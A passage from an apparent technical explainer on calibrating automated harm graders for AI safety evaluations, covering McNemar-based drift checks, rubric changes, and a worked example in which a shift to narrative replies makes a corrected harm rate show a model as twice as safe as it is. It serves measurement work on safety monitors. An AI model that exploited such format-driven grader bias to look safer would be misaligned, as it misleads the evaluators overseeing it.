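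A team can find out when this is necessary by having each new version grade the same small set. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, and the smallest change required about 100, but yes-or-no harm verdicts contain less information than essay marks. At least six verdicts have to change, all in the same direction, before McNemar's test is significant, so a set of 20 replies would reveal only a very large shift. A few hundred replies, many of them borderline, would be more useful.

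A new rubric can change both how strict the grader is and what counts as harmful. If any forbidden information counted as harmful under the old rubric but only usable help counts under the new one, some human labels are out of date. People have to label the replies again before anyone can measure the grader's errors.

A change in the mix of response formats can make a corrected rate wrong even when the grader and rubric stay the same. Suppose a team calibrates the HarmBench classifier on equal numbers of plain and narrative replies. Its combined error rates are 0.24 and 0.18, and for a model that writes both formats equally often, the correction gives the true rate of 20%. If the model then switches entirely to stories but its true rate stays at 20%, the same correction gives (0.24 − 0.18) / 0.58, or about 10%, which makes the model appear twice as safe as it is.

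A team can avoid some relabeling by storing the grader's error rates separately for each response format. When the mix of formats changes, the team can correct the measured harmfulness rate for each format and average the results, weighted by each format's new share. A format that wasn't in the calibration set still requires new labels.

| Method | Labeled data needed |
|---|---|
| Checklist for each request | No labeled replies, but experts have to write a checklist for every request |
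| Panel or rotation | None to cancel differences between graders; trusted labels to detect a bias they share |
| Severity adjustment | Replies that several raters have graded, and trusted labels to set the zero point; confirmed restyled replies to correct for format |
| Temperature scaling | Labeled replies similar to those the guard will grade |
| Contextual calibration | None |
| Separate cut-offs by format | Harmful and harmless labeled replies in each format |
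| Rogan-Gladen, including the test in *Noisy but Valid* | Harmful and harmless labeled replies in each format, and from each tested model unless the error rates are known to match |
| Prediction-powered inference and PPI++ | A random labeled sample of each tested model's replies |
| Regression on length and style | None to run it; human labels or confirmed restyled replies to avoid removing real differences in harm |
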